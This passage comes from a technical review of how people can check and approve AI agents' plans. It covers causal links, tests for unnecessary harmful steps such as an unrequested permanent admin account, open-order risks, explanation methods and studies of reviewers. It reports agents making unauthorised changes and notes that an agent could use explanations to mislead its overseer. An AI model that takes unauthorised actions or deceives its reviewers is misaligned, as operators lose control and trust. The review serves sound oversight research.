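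Other work examines the role the harm plays in the plan. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) turns several ethical principles into tests. Its do-no-harm test rejects a plan if leaving out some of the plan's steps would avoid a harm that is present at the end. A second test determines whether the harm is a means to the goal by deleting the harmful effect from one or more steps, keeping the steps themselves, and checking whether the plan still achieves the goal.

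The second test is informative when the agent gets its only token by creating the account. Deleting a6 breaks the plan, but deleting only its effect `standing_admin` does not. The task uses the token but not the lasting account, so the overseer should look for a tool that supplies the token without creating the account. But a principle that forbids harm only as a means would permit the account, so an overseer should also use the do-no-harm test. Checking either one is co-NP-complete, because a program may have to try many combinations of deletions.

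Lindner and colleagues also point out a gap in `dont-disturb`. The constraint ignores harm already present at the start, so an agent could remove an old permanent account and create it again later in the plan. The do-no-harm test rejects re-creating the account, but it allows temporary harm that the agent repairs before the end, which `dont-disturb` forbids.

### Extra actions by language model agents

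Agents sometimes add steps nobody requested. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 models that each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task had a list of authorised changes, and a program flagged every change outside it. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2 per cent included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

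The links would help with only some of these cases. In overreach tasks, the user might ask for a reply to a customer, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. The comment supports no part of the goal, so the search from the goal would leave it unmarked. These tasks accounted for about 63 of the 337 runs with an unauthorised change. About 192 came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the Q3 plan email" when two emails fit. In those runs, the agent takes the right kind of step but may act on the wrong object, and the step's link to the goal would look normal.

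A language model can also judge each action directly, without an action model. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, count an action as aligned if it follows the user's instruction, causes no unauthorised harm and plausibly contributes to the task. They tested three methods on 2,264 actions with human labels. With two earlier methods, roughly half the flagged actions were false alarms. Their own method, DeAction, reached 89.9 per cent precision with GPT-5.1 Thinking and caught 76.8 per cent of the misaligned actions. Actions that obeyed malicious instructions planted in the agent's environment were easier to detect than harmful or irrelevant actions that arose from the agent's own mistakes. Action a6 would belong in the second group if nobody had planted it.

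DeAction's precision would be lower in ordinary use. In the benchmark, 44 per cent of the actions were misaligned, and the figures imply that DeAction flagged about 7 per cent of the acceptable ones. If only one action in a hundred were misaligned and its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms. These results do measure oversight, but by a program that checks individual actions, and they do not show whether causal links would have helped it.

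### Harms and precautions that the links get wrong

Neither search can find a harm that the action model omits, such as an account that a required installer also creates. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein consider incomplete models inevitable in practice (*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, 2022). The agent may not notice the harm either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In 68 per cent of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

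Some harms are hard to name, even for a careful author. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, discusses unintended changes to what people know or believe. For example, an agent that archives the logs somewhere new may leave a colleague believing they are still in the old place. Gradual waste is also hard to specify. Weld and Etzioni considered requiring the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but a planner might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

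Harm can also come from a combination of steps that the task needs. Suppose a support job requires the agent to read customer records and to open a connection to an outside supplier. Either is acceptable alone, but the overseer does not want both at once. A `dont-disturb` constraint can express this as "no customer records in memory or no outside connection", and the violation test then flags whichever step makes both conditions true. If every way of doing the job needs both at the same time, removing steps cannot solve the problem, and someone has to change the tools or decide whether the job is worth the risk.

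If the stated goal is itself harmful, the search from the goal gives the wrong reassurance. A user who asks for a permanent account for an intruder makes `standing_admin` a goal condition, and a6 becomes fully supported. The removal test then reports that a6 is necessary, which is true and beside the point. Protected conditions still work, because they take priority over the goal. The principle of double effect, as Lindner and colleagues formalise it, also rejects any plan whose goal contains a condition marked as harmful. For the same reason, the agent should not be the one that writes the formal goal. If it translates the user's request and adds `standing_admin`, every later check will treat the account as something the user wanted. (A plan can misstate its purpose in other ways, which only its execution reveals.)

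The searches can also flag a sensible precaution. If the action model mistakenly omits a4's requirement for `logs_archived`, link 5 disappears and archiving the logs, like creating the account, becomes a step with no consumer. Every form of the removal test would classify it as removable. The method that minimises changed conditions would favour a plan without the archive, because that plan makes one fewer change. A program that automatically deleted such steps would turn a careful plan into one that destroys the only copy of the logs.

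A protected condition can prevent this. If the initial state lists `logs_on_disk`, the overseer can require "`logs_on_disk` or `logs_archived`" throughout the plan. Deleting the logs then violates the constraint unless an archive exists. The planner can avoid the violation by running a3 first, which gives the precaution a recorded purpose again. The removal test will also keep a3, as long as the program rechecks the protected conditions along with the goal each time it deletes a step.

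## Approving a plan whose order is left open

After the overseer has settled which steps belong in a plan, their order may still be partly open. Approving a partial-order plan means accepting every order it permits, because the agent may follow any of them. The planning method of least commitment can also serve as an approval policy, in which the overseer fixes an order, a file or a recipient only where the choice matters and leaves the rest to the agent.

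### Counting the possible orders

There are 6! = 720 ways to arrange six steps. In the server plan, four of the steps form a chain: get the token (a1), stop the service (a2), delete the logs (a4), restart the service (a5). Archiving (a3) has to come before deletion, which leaves three places for it in the chain. The permanent account (a6) can then go anywhere after the token:

| Place of the archive step | Order without a6 | Places for a6 |
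|---|---|---|
| Before the token | a3, a1, a2, a4, a5 | 4 |
| Between token and stop | a1, a3, a2, a4, a5 | 5 |
| Between stop and deletion | a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 | 5 |

The plan therefore permits 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 orders, about 2 per cent of the 720.

A program can count the orders of a larger plan by asking which step could come first. Let N(S) be the number of orders for a set S of remaining steps, with N(∅) = 1. Then

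N(S) = Σ N(S \ {a})

where the sum covers every step a in S that doesn't have to wait for another step in S. The server plan can start with a1, which leaves 10 ways to finish, or with a3, which leaves 4. The program may have to store a number for every subset of the steps, which means about a million for 20 steps and a trillion for 40.

Instead of reading every possible order, the overseer can take each pair of steps with no fixed order and ask whether it matters which comes first. The server plan has six such pairs. Archiving can come before or after getting the token and stopping the service, and creating the account can come before or after every other step except getting the token. A plan with 20 steps has at most 190 such pairs, however many orders it permits. This review can still miss a harm that appears only when three or more steps run in a particular order.

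### What open order saves, and what it risks

The overseer can dispute each remaining ordering individually because each has a recorded reason. Independent parts of a plan are also easier to review. Suppose two jobs of five steps each run on separate servers and share no conditions. Their steps can be interleaved in 252 ways, but the overseer can read two lists of five steps and approve each list separately. The agent can reorder steps without new approval if it keeps to the recorded orderings. If the token is slow to arrive, for example, the agent can archive the logs while it waits. Restarting the service before deleting the logs would break a recorded ordering, so the agent would have to ask for approval again.

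All of this relies on the action model. If two steps interact in a way the model omits, one order may be harmless and another harmful. Someone who approves an open order accepts the interactions in every order the plan allows, whereas approving a fixed list means accepting only those in a single order, which the approver may have seen work before. A language model's list may also reflect sensible habits that nobody has written down, and removing its unexplained orderings loses them.

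### Archiving logs that are still growing

In 9 of the 14 orders, the agent archives the logs before it stops the service. The service keeps adding lines to the logs after the agent copies them, so deleting the logs destroys the only copy of those lines. If the agent copies the logs at 10:00 and stops the service at 10:05, five minutes of records are lost.

The plan passes every check in all 14 orders. `logs_archived` becomes true at a3, and no step makes it false. The protected condition "`logs_on_disk` or `logs_archived`" also holds throughout. In the action model, the archive stays complete permanently, but a running service makes it out of date almost immediately.

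The agent's original list was safe because it stopped the service first. The program that removed unnecessary orderings dropped this one because nothing in the action model required it. The harm is also more likely than 9 in 14. Archiving needs only ordinary user access, so a program that starts each step as soon as possible would archive the logs at the beginning.

Adding `service_stopped` to the preconditions of a3 solves the problem. This creates a causal link from a2 to a3, so archiving must happen after the service is stopped and before the logs are deleted. Only the account step can still move, and its five possible positions give five orders. If the overseer has already removed that step, the only order left is the agent's own list without its last step. Least commitment therefore has little benefit for a plan this small.

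The correction also lengthens the outage, since the service is now down while the agent copies the logs. For large logs, the agent could copy most of them first, stop the service and then copy the new lines. The deletion step would then depend on the second copying step.

A rule based on files and other resources can help to find such cases. *FAOPs* (2026), which describes a way to compile agent workflows, treats steps a and b as independent only if

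Write(a) ∩ (Read(b) ∪ Write(b)) = ∅ and Write(b) ∩ Read(a) = ∅

Two steps conflict if either writes something that the other reads or writes. If it is unclear whether a step reads or writes a resource, the rule counts it as writing. If the description of a2 says that stopping the service affects the log files, a2 conflicts with a3, which reads them, and the compiler keeps the two steps in their listed order. If the description mentions only the service's process, the rule finds no conflict. *FAOPs* also warns that something outside the workflow may change data between two reads, so it calls for a fixed copy of the data. The running service is one such outside writer.

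Another check is to run both orders in a sandbox while the service writes its usual logs, then compare the archives. Checking for error messages would not be enough, because every step succeeds in either order.

A cautious reviewer would keep the agent's listed order around any step that can't be undone, unless someone has shown that the order doesn't matter. Leaving the order open is much less risky for steps that only read data, as long as nothing changes that data.

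### Files, recipients and other open choices

A plan can leave a step's arguments open as well as its place in the order. In the format that Kovalenko and Redchych describe, a later call can refer to an earlier result. For example, `$1.events[0].id` means the identifier of the first event returned by call 1. An overseer who approves deleting that event doesn't yet know which meeting it is.

As with order, approval is safe only if every permitted value would be acceptable. The choices also multiply. If the agent may pick one of three archive locations and one of ten log files, the 14 orders become 420 different ways to carry out the plan. Some of these choices can wait, and others should not:

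| Open choice | When to settle it |
|---|---|
| Search terms, or which public page to read | During execution |
| Where to store the archive | During execution, from a list of approved locations |
| Which file to delete | Before approval, unless every file in a stated set is expendable |
| Who receives an email or a payment | Before approval |
| Which account to use or change, and with what rights | Before approval |
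| How much to spend | During execution, below an approved limit |

Plans that use the wrong object are common, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* showed with ambiguous requests, and causal links don't reveal the mistake.

Some arguments depend on information that the agent has yet to collect. The overseer can let the agent read first, then approve the remaining steps with the actual names filled in. Kovalenko and Redchych's rules fit this approach. A destructive call may run only after the user has confirmed a proposal, every write must follow a read of the state it changes, and the agent may not repeat a write if doing so would change anything further. A program can check all three rules by replaying the trace.

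A value fixed early may go out of date. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books a flight for the 14th. A check just before the booking could catch the change. In Khan's tests, a method that detects conflicting changes increased token use by about 8 per cent on one workload, whereas locking the shared data multiplied it by up to 2.3.

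An agent may also leave its method open. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that writes a fix, sees two tests fail and tries another fix, with no limit on the number of attempts. An overseer could approve two named fixes. If both failed, the agent would have to stop and ask.

### Plans that rely on guesses

Language models differ in how much of a plan they fix before they have the facts. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this with Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. The study shows what happens when a plan that looks complete contains guesses. It doesn't show how often agents leave the order of steps open, because it uses "commitment" to mean relying on facts the agent has not observed.

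In one set of 100 problems, the agent had to reach a coin in a building of nine rooms without knowing how the rooms were connected. A conservative agent planned only as far as its observations allowed. An aggressive agent guessed the missing connections and planned all the way to the coin. Some aggressive agents also received accurate statistics, such as one room being west of another 83 per cent of the time. When the language models wrote the plans directly, nearly every attempt eventually reached the coin, but the costs differed:

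| Strategy | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Aggressive at first, conservative after failures, with statistics | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Without statistics, guessing saved less than one model call per problem and caused almost three failures. With statistics, it saved about two calls but still failed more often than the conservative strategy. These figures are averages over the three models.

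The results were less clear when models wrote PDDL for a classical planner. On a set of household tasks, DeepSeek-Flash averaged 11.6 failed attempts with the conservative strategy and 10.7 with the aggressive one, so avoiding guesses did not help. Models that wrote PDDL also treated likely connections almost as facts. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put a connection back into its description after observing that it did not exist.

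A wrong guess that appears to work is more worrying for an overseer than one that fails at once. In 20 per cent of the aggressive agents' planning rounds on the coin problems, a move succeeded but led to a different room from the one named in the plan. The agent usually discovered the mistake only when a later action failed. On a real server, an agent might similarly edit the wrong file and notice two steps later.

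Huang and colleagues recommend the conservative strategy when failures are harmful or irreversible. Their environments are artificial and rejected actions do no damage, so failed attempts measure safety only roughly. A conservative agent would also need more approvals, between four and five per coin problem if the overseer reviewed every new part of the plan. One compromise is to approve information-gathering in advance and require a new approval before any lasting change based on a guess.

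### Running independent steps in parallel

Many systems leave the order of steps open to save time. An early example is LLMCompiler, in which a language model writes all the calls at once and puts a placeholder wherever one needs another's result. A scheduler starts each call as soon as its inputs are ready, replacing the placeholders with real values. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) compares this system with ReAct, in which the model makes one call, reads the result and then chooses the next.

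| Task | ReAct | LLMCompiler | Correct or successful, ReAct → LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing two searches | 7.1 s | 4.0 s | 62.5% → 62.0% |
| Film recommendations, eight searches | 20.5 s | 5.5 s | 72.5% → 77.1% |
| Questions mixing searches and arithmetic | 35.9 s | 16.7 s | 89.1% → 89.4% |
| Online shopping | 19.9 s | 26.7 s | 35.2% → 55.6% |

These results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. LLMCompiler was slower at shopping partly because it spent time planning, but it examined more products and chose better ones. The tools in the first three tasks only looked things up or calculated, so running them in a bad order could produce a wrong answer but no lasting damage.

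The server plan shows how much riskier this becomes when calls change things. Like declared data flow, placeholders would record only the three uses of the admin token. Those three constraints would allow the scheduler 180 orders, of which only 14 satisfy the action model. It could start deleting the logs immediately, while the archive step was still copying them. Even if the deletion step took the archive's location as an input, 90 orders would still be allowed.

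Newer systems record more kinds of dependency. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to write a dependency graph before it acts. An arrow in the graph means that a call needs either the output of an earlier call or a change of state that the earlier call makes. The trained model completed 59.9 per cent of the tasks in ToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, compared with 55.5 per cent for the best system based on GPT-4.1.

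Parallel calls alone did not produce this gain. Without the new training, a model of the same size completed 30.9 per cent of tasks with serial calls and 29.3 per cent with parallel calls that ignored dependencies. When Yue and colleagues removed the training reward for producing correct graphs and following them, success on a single attempt fell from 49.7 to 44.6 per cent and the agent took slightly fewer turns. They suggest the agent was making calls before the inputs were ready. The training also taught the model to search for tools more effectively, so the graph accounts for only part of the improvement. The tests used simulated tools.

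Current models make mistakes about which calls must wait for others. In *PeakBench*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran 300 workflows in a sandbox and changed the order of calls to see which dependencies were real. They then asked eight models to identify the dependencies from the task and the tool descriptions. GPT-5 did best with an F1 of 0.839, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.764, and GPT-4.1 came last with 0.663. F1 gives invented and missing dependencies equal weight, although missing ones are the greater risk. The sandbox test looked for failures such as missing inputs, so it could have overlooked a dependency like the one between archiving and stopping the service.

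A correct dependency graph doesn't guarantee that steps can safely run together. Starting every call as soon as the correct dependencies allowed took 8.6 seconds on average, compared with 15.2 seconds for one call at a time. But it also doubled *PeakBench*'s measure of overload, which combines how far and for how long the calls exceed the machine's capacity. A scheduler that accounted for memory, processor use and other limits took 9.1 seconds and caused no more overload than running one call at a time.

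Parallel work can be slower than sequential work. *SquidAgent* (2026) reports a writing task in which four appendices referred to one another. Agents wrote 34 to 41 words per second in parallel and 45 to 51 in sequence.

A plan that allows two steps to run in either order also does not necessarily allow them to run at the same time. For example, both steps might add a line to the same configuration file. Either order works, but if both read the file before either saves it, one line is lost. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* describes a planning method that records such conflicts as separate constraints, and an overseer should expect to see these constraints in any plan that permits parallel steps.

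Some schedulers go further and start a step before the information it needs has arrived. *Neural Agent Compiler* (2026) trains a controller to choose between acting now, waiting and running a step speculatively. Speculation is reasonable for a search whose result the agent can discard. It would be a poor choice for a payment or a deletion, so an approval should list the steps the scheduler may start early.

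## Explaining a plan's causal links to a person

An overseer has to understand a plan to approve it sensibly, and a table of eleven causal links is hard to read. Programs can turn the links into answers, sentences or diagrams. Researchers can measure understanding by asking people questions about the plan or having them carry it out, and satisfaction by asking them to rate the explanation. Neither measure reveals much about error detection, which has to be tested on plans with known faults. An overseer might correctly explain why the agent stops the service, find the explanation clear, and still approve the permanent admin account.

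### What people ask about a plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people animations of three plans. In one a family crossed a river, in another trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and in the last a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants, who had no background in planning, replayed each animation and wrote down questions until they ran out. They asked 168:

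| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is this step in the plan? | 75 |
| Why this step at this point, and not that one? | 35 |
| Why is that step not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why does this step happen at this time? | 14 |
| Why does this step come before that one? | 10 |
| Other questions | 17 |

Causal links and recorded orderings are enough to answer half of the questions, those about why a step is present or why it comes before another. Most of the rest are about things the plan does not do, so answering them takes some knowledge of other possible plans.

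For two of the animations, the instructions limited participants to questions about decisions or actions in the plan, which favours "why" questions. But the first animation had no such limit, and 65 of the 67 questions about it were "why" questions. A bigger limitation is that the participants watched harmless plans out of curiosity. Someone deciding whether to let an agent run on a server might ask more often what else a step changes.

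Krarup and colleagues classed 90 per cent of the questions as contrastive, meaning that they compare something in the plan with an alternative, even if the person doesn't state the alternative. When it is unstated, an answer may address the wrong one. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he was a robber. An agent asked "Why are you creating a permanent admin account?" could make the same mistake. If it answers that maintenance scripts need admin rights, it has explained why the account is an admin account, but not why the task needs a new account.

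### Answering with a second plan

Krarup and colleagues answer contrastive questions by generating an alternative plan to compare with the original. Their program turns the question into a constraint φ and adds it to the original planning problem Π. Any plan for the restricted problem, written Π × φ, solves Π and satisfies φ. A planner solves the restricted problem, VAL checks the result against the original action model, and the program shows the two plans side by side. The person can then question the new plan, which adds another constraint, or return to an earlier version and try something else.

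Suppose an overseer asks why the agent doesn't restart the service before deleting the logs. If the agent may restart the service only once, the restricted problem has no solution, because deletion needs a stopped service and the goal needs a running one. If it may restart the service twice, the shortest plan has seven steps and stops and starts the service twice. The overseer can see that the suggestion would cause an extra outage.

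The method is least reliable for questions about why a step is present, which people asked most. Krarup and colleagues randomly generated 840 questions about plans for competition problems and gave the planner three minutes for most of them. It found no plan for 25 per cent of the questions about why a step was present, compared with about 8 per cent of the others. Such a failure doesn't show that the step is indispensable. Causal links avoid the problem because they explain the existing plan.

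In a second study, 20 people questioned a plan for two warehouse robots. Half of them saw the differences between the original and the new plan in colour, with the costs highlighted. The others saw the two plans side by side without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported significance is too strong for a test on 20 people, so the analysis apparently counted every rating as a separate observation. The study shows that people like highlighting, but it doesn't show whether replanning helps them understand, because both groups received a new plan.

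Several participants wanted to know the logic behind a step, which comparing two plans does not show. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations do not use the plans' causal structure. They suggest that a better answer would name the condition for which the planner needed a replacement step.

### Following the links to the goal

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, use causal links to prove why a step is there. Write CR(s, p, s′) if step s supplies condition p to step s′, and Nec(s) if the plan needs s. For a plan without larger tasks, two rules are enough:

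CR(s, g, goal) ⇒ Nec(s)

CR(s, p, s′) ∧ Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s)

These rules accept the same steps as the search from the goal, and each proof also gives the chain of reasons. For the admin token, a program can build the proof from links 2, 6 and 10. As a sentence, the proof is "The agent gets the token to stop the service, so that it can delete the logs and free disk space." There is no such proof for the permanent account.

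These rules establish less than the word "needs" implies. Seegebarth and colleagues point out that a different plan might reach the goal without the step. The rules also accept a step that this plan could do without, such as creating a permanent account that issues a second token for the restart. Each link in that proof would be correct, but the overseer would still wrongly believe that the plan needs the account. The removal test is a useful check before anyone reads the explanation.

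A step can also have many proofs. The server plan has three chains from the token to the goal, and the number of chains can grow exponentially with a step's distance from the goal. Seegebarth and colleagues tested their program on a smartphone assistant's plan with 26 steps, grouped into 21 larger tasks. Given two seconds per item, it found between 1 and 8,147 explanations for each, with an average of 961. The test measured only speed and involved no users, so it doesn't show which explanations a person would want.

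Some explanations can be shortened by referring to the larger task that a step belongs to. Seegebarth and colleagues have further rules under which a plan needs a step if that step is part of a task the plan needs. The assistant can then explain that choosing a recipient is part of sending a picture, instead of going through every button press that follows. The server plan could likewise group archiving and deletion under "clear the logs".

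Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation* turns these proofs into English or German. In 2014 Pascal Bercher and colleagues used explanations of this type in an assistant that helps people set up a home theatre. According to Krarup and colleagues, the assistant explains a step by giving the set of reasons it is in the plan. *User-Centered Planning*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, uses the same task to discuss how a planner should present a plan, monitor its steps and repair it. Someone setting up a home theatre carries out the steps themselves and is likely to discover a misunderstanding when no picture appears, but an overseer who misunderstands an agent's plan may get no such signal.

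### Leaving out what the listener can infer

Even one chain can contain more than a person wants to know. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* describes a common rule for shortening it, the redundancy constraint, under which speakers should not mention what their listener already knows or could infer. In its example, two people are furnishing a room, and one proposes putting a green couch in the study, where they already plan to put a green chair. The speaker can add that this makes a matching pair or let the listener infer it. In the server example, the engineer already knows that stopping a service requires admin rights and that deleting files frees space, so "The token is for stopping the service before the deletion" would be enough.

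A program that follows this rule has to predict what the listener will infer. *Using Plan Reasoning in the Generation of Plan Descriptions* (Young, 1996) treats reading a description as a search in which the reader fills in the missing parts of a plan. Its program models which complete plans a reader would arrive at, given the reader's preferences and limited ability to reason. *Cooperative Plan Identification* (Young, 1999) describes a system that generates short candidate descriptions and tests them against such a model.

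Young also tested the system with people. Those who followed its instructions made fewer errors and achieved a higher percentage of their goals than those who followed instructions from other methods. Performance is a better measure of understanding than a rating. However, the errors were mistakes in following a plan, so the result doesn't show that participants would have noticed a mistake in the plan itself.

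Brevity is risky in an audit because a cooperative reader fills in missing reasons, even where none exist. If the agent creates the permanent account just before the restart, and the description omits the purpose of both steps, an overseer may assume that the restart needs the account. A safer program would omit only links that the overseer would reconstruct correctly, and would always report when a step has no link to a later one. It could write "No later step uses the permanent account" in one line, using only the link table.

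### Telling the whole plan

*PlanVerb*, by Canal, Krivić and colleagues, describes a program that narrates a complete plan. Someone first labels every action in the action model with a verb, a subject and any other parts of the sentence. The program then finds the causal links and uses them to connect the steps. If a step directly prepares for the next one, the program joins the two with a word such as "so". If it supports a later one, the program adds a phrase such as "which will allow me to later". The user can choose among five levels of explanation, from no reasons to every causal link. The program can also merge repetitive steps, such as a robot's journey through several rooms.

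Canal and colleagues showed 42 people two descriptions of the same plan for two office robots. One listed every step without reasons, and the other was a summary with reasons. Some read the list first and the rest the summary. All answered multiple-choice questions about why particular steps were in the plan.

| | Every step, no reasons | Summary with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about half | over 80% |
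| "Don't know", per question | 20–40% | at most 2.4% |
| Confidence in the answers (out of 7) | 4.11 | 5.67 |
| Ease of answering (out of 5) | 2.45 | 4.02 |

This is fairly direct evidence that causal links help people understand a plan, and it includes measures of satisfaction. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The version with reasons was also a summary, so part of the gain may have come from having less to read. The questions also asked for reasons that this version could state outright, so the test partly measured whether people could find the right sentence.

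The reasons came from the plan's own causal links, so readers who felt confident were usually right to. Reasons that a language model wrote in free text would not be guaranteed to match those links. Nobody in the study read a false reason, but a false reason that fitted the plan well might raise confidence just as much.

### When the overseer has a different action model

An overseer may understand every sentence of an explanation and still think the plan is wrong, because they have a different idea of how the tools work. *Model reconciliation*, a method that Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues introduced in 2017, explains a plan by correcting the listener's action model. Let M be the listener's model and π the agent's plan. The program looks for the smallest set of corrections ε such that

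π is an optimal plan in M + ε

Suppose the overseer doesn't know that deleting the logs requires a stopped service. In the overseer's model, the agent needs only two steps, archiving the logs and deleting them. The agent's five-step plan, without the permanent account, therefore looks wasteful and seems to interrupt the service needlessly. It is enough to tell the overseer that deletion requires a stopped service. With that precondition added to the overseer's model, the five-step plan is the shortest possible. A proof from the causal links would also include the precondition, but it would not identify it as the one fact the overseer lacked.

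Requiring the plan to be optimal also helps with the account. The six-step plan is one step longer than necessary, so accurate corrections cannot make it optimal. An agent could justify the account only with a false correction, such as a claim that the restart requires `standing_admin`.

The original version of the method requires knowledge of the listener's model. A 2018 extension works with a set of possible models, but Krarup and colleagues note that both versions handle only optimal plans for classical problems. Their own method of adding constraints does not require knowledge of the listener's beliefs, but the listener must work out where the two models differ.

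Reconciliation also assumes that the listener is mistaken, not the agent. If an overseer knows that stopping the service also turns off the audit log, but the agent's action model omits this effect, the program would correct the overseer by stating that the log stays on. For an audit, a program should report the disagreement without settling it, so that someone can check what the tool does.

An agent with a good model of its overseer could also mislead them deliberately. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how an agent can use such a model either to act as people expect or to change their expectations through explanation, and shows that the same techniques support obfuscation and lies. It would therefore be wise to keep the explaining program separate from the agent whose plan it explains.

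In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues studied model reconciliation in a mock search-and-rescue mission where a human commander worked with a robot. They examined how people responded to the explanations and how their trust in the robot developed. Trust is a difficult measure for oversight because the method is designed to make the listener accept the plan. A test for overseers would also need plans they should reject.

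### Graphs, direct text and stories

Diagrams are an obvious alternative to prose. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that draws an editable graph while a person plans something with a language model. The graph represents the user's reasoning, not an agent's steps. For a holiday, it might show that group size affects the type of accommodation, which in turn affects the budget. An arrow means that one consideration makes another possible, limits it or determines it. If the system has misunderstood something, the user can correct that node or arrow without explaining everything again.

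Twelve experienced users of language models tried both CogInstrument and an ordinary chat based on the same model. They planned trips, fitness routines or courses of study, and partway through each task a researcher introduced three conflicting constraints. On a 17-item questionnaire, CogInstrument averaged 5.80 out of 7 and the ordinary chat averaged 3.34. Participants reported that they could see dependencies more clearly and had more control with CogInstrument, but they also found it more mentally demanding. A standard usability scale showed no advantage for it.

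These figures measure satisfaction and people's impressions of their understanding. Wang and colleagues based the questionnaire on the abilities their system was meant to provide, which probably favoured it. They did not measure the quality of the finished plans or how accurately the program extracted the links. Some participants rarely edited the graph but used it to check whether the model had drifted from their priorities. Checking is closer to an overseer's job than editing is, but the researchers did not count how often these participants were right.

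CogInstrument stores the assistant's suggestions separately from what the user has confirmed, and a suggestion becomes part of the user's reasoning only after the user explicitly approves it. This design would carry over well to agents, whose interfaces could treat goal conditions the same way. If an agent proposed `standing_admin` as a goal, then until the user accepted it, the goal would remain a proposal and the account would not count as supported.

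Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared ways of explaining causal graphs in words. They used statistical causal graphs, not plans. One graph showed how private tutoring affects test scores, and another how interest rates affect inflation. All 240 participants saw the graphs. Half also read a direct explanation, which named the variables and described their relationships. The other half read a story that presented the same facts through events that happened to characters.

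The story group answered 91.5 per cent of the questions correctly and the direct group 87.9 per cent. The main statistical test found no reliable difference (p = 0.57), although a secondary analysis did (p = 0.04). Most participants answered all six questions correctly, so neither format had much room to do better. The story's clearest advantage, about nine percentage points, was on questions about what happens to an effect when an intermediate variable stays fixed. For example, tutoring may change scores partly by changing how much students sleep, and holding sleep constant removes that part of the effect. Readers of the story felt more present in the situation but did not trust the model more.

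This measures understanding against objectively correct answers. But both groups had the graph, so the comparison doesn't show whether the graph itself helped.

In a second study, 24 people were given all three formats and could choose which to use. All of them used the graph or its values to get an idea of the structure. Twenty used the direct text to check details, such as whether an effect was positive or negative, and many found the story useful for unfamiliar subjects. But 22 complained about length, repetition or jargon, and seven found irrelevant or distracting detail in the story. Twenty-one said they would prefer a short explanation or graph first, with more detail on request or as the situation changed.

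An interface for agents' plans could follow that preference by keeping the link graph visible and explaining any arrow the overseer selects in a sentence. Plan graphs are easier to read in one respect, because each arrow shows the condition that one step supplies to another, so nobody has to guess whether its effect is positive or negative. Of the six steps in the server plan, only the permanent account would have no arrow leaving it. An overseer could spot that without reading any text, at least in a plan this small.

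## Measuring whether reviewers catch more

A step with no outgoing arrow is easy to see in a six-step plan, at least for someone looking for one. To learn whether reviewers catch such steps in practice, researchers have to give them a mix of faulty and sound plans and measure both the catch rate, which is the share of faulty plans they reject, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound plans they reject. Both rates are necessary because a reviewer who rejects every plan has a perfect catch rate.

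No published experiment appears to have compared these rates for agents' plans with and without causal links. The user studies from planning research measured how well people understood sound plans, and LLM-GRCR measured how often repaired plans worked. More relevant evidence comes from experiments where people or models looked for faults in agents' finished work, single commands, plans without recorded reasons, and worked solutions to puzzles.

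### Finding errors in finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with Magentic-UI, a system in which a person supervises a web-browsing agent. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology firm worked with the agent on everyday tasks. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of the six people noticed.

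The next study compared three types of summary of a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited answer explained the result in text, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people each used all three types, reviewing two wrong answers and one right answer with each type.

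| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 min |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 min |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 min |

Only six judgements separate the best catch rate from the worst. Each design also had its own tasks, so the specification may have had errors that were easier to catch. For some tasks, the researchers decided during the study that "insufficient information" was also a correct response. The ranking is little more than a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study to test.

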